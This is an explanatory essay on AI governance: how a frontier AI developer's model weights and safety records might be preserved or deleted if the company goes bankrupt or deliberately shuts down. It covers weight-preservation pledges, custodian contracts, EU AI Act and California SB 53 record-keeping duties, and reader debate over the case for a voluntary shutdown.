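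In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic says it will preserve weights except in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete them. It also says it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

That last sentence addresses a gap that Mowshowitz had pointed out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*: a promise limited to a company's lifetime leaves the models dependent on its survival. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic commit to having others look after the weights until they are safe to release, which would be stronger than an intention to try.

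If a company that had promised to keep its model weights for its lifetime went bankrupt, the promise would probably not bind its trustee, who could sell the weights to a buyer that planned to delete them. It is also unclear when a company's lifetime ends. A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for at least three years to settle its affairs, but by then it may have no staff or money to store the weights.

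A developer could make its promise to keep a model's weights outlast the company by signing a contract with a custodian and paying for storage in advance. *Proof of retention* argues that publishing proofs is safer than handing over a copy, because it creates no new copy to steal, but the proofs stop if the company closes. As a compromise, the developer could choose and pay the custodian now but transfer the weights only when its cash falls to an agreed level. The contract should also specify who may order deletion if the model proves too dangerous to keep. A small panel of outside security experts would be better placed to decide this than a trustee.

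### Records after the company has gone

Long after a model is retired, somebody may need to know how it worked. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can keep influencing people's behaviour and decisions. For example, if a bank used a model to write its lending rules, it could go on rejecting applicants under those rules after the developer had closed. Anyone investigating the rejections would need the model's test results and release notes.

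Article 18 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to keep such records. The provider of a high-risk AI system must keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. These are the technical documentation, the quality-management records, the EU declaration of conformity and, where an outside body has assessed the system, that body's decisions and the changes it approved. If a provider puts a system on the market in 2028 and fails in 2030, the documents should remain available until 2038.

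The article also requires each EU country to set the conditions under which the documents stay available if a provider, or its authorised representative, goes bankrupt or stops operating there before the ten years are over. It does not specify who should store them or who should pay, so this may differ between countries.

Article 18 would cover only part of what a frontier developer leaves behind. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and does not cover a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful. It does not require anyone to keep the weights. The duty is not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a July 2026 amendment whose changes are shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to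 meet EU safety rules, such as toys.

Article 54, in a separate part of the Act, is more useful for frontier models. It generally requires a non-EU provider of a general-purpose model to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after its release. If a US developer closed, its documentation could therefore survive in the representative's files, provided somebody kept paying the representative.

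US law covers less. California's SB 53 lets developers black out sensitive parts of the safety documents they publish, but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. It does not appear to specify who must keep them if the developer no longer exists.

Congress could extend the US rule for patients' records in healthcare bankruptcies to an AI developer's safety records. When a bankrupt healthcare business can't afford to store its patients' records, the trustee must give patients and insurers a year to claim them, then offer whatever is left to federal agencies before destroying it. Nobody has as strong a reason to claim a filter's test results as patients have to claim their own files, so Congress would also have to require a government institute to take the safety records.

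### Closing a solvent company because of the danger

Everything so far assumes that the developer has run out of money. *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that a leading company close by choice and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe. The essay disputes a common argument among developers that stopping is pointless because somebody else will build the same thing. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business over the risk of human extinction, governments might take the risk seriously and other companies might believe that coordination was possible.

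The essay's author admits that one closure probably would not lead to good regulation or an industry-wide slowdown, but thinks closing is better than racing ahead while doing a little safety research. A company could also stop building stronger models and spend all its remaining money on safety research and coordination.

Readers objected that rivals would continue if one company shut down. One imagined a less scrupulous chief executive telling investors the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a new safety technique. Customers would move to the remaining companies, which might have weaker safeguards. The objection is serious if the company that closes is the most careful one. The counterargument is that its researchers would stop making models more capable, which could slow progress even if most customers moved within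 a week.

The signal a shutdown sends also depends on which company shuts down. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down*, one commenter thought that only a shutdown by OpenAI or Anthropic would be taken seriously, and that people would see any other as a loss-making company's excuse. A developer that waits until it is nearly insolvent to shut down therefore loses most of the political effect.

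Another reader expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research for national-security reasons and pass them to a government programme or a better-connected company. Someone replied that the odds of this were about even, and doubted that officials could assemble an equally good team. Officials would probably have to buy the weights or ask Congress for a new law. If the company deleted its models before the announcement, the government would have less to demand, but researchers would lose the evidence that might convince others of the danger.

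A Delaware company generally needs approval from its board and the holders of a majority of the votes to dissolve. Anthropic's co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, so if the board agreed, they might be able to approve a dissolution without other shareholders' support.

Computing contracts are a bigger problem, and neither the essay nor its readers discussed them. A developer with commitments like Anthropic's would still owe most of the money due under them after its revenue stopped. It would soon be insolvent, and a court would take charge of its models. A trustee might then have to sell the weights for the highest price, even though the company had closed because it considered them too dangerous. If the directors deleted the weights first, creditors could sue them for destroying the company's most valuable property.

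Some readers preferred a milder version, in which the company stops training stronger models but keeps selling the ones it has. This would preserve the safety team and the revenue, but the company would still owe money for computing capacity it had planned to use for training. A board that wants the option to stop completely or partly would therefore have to negotiate the right to cancel that capacity before signing the contracts.
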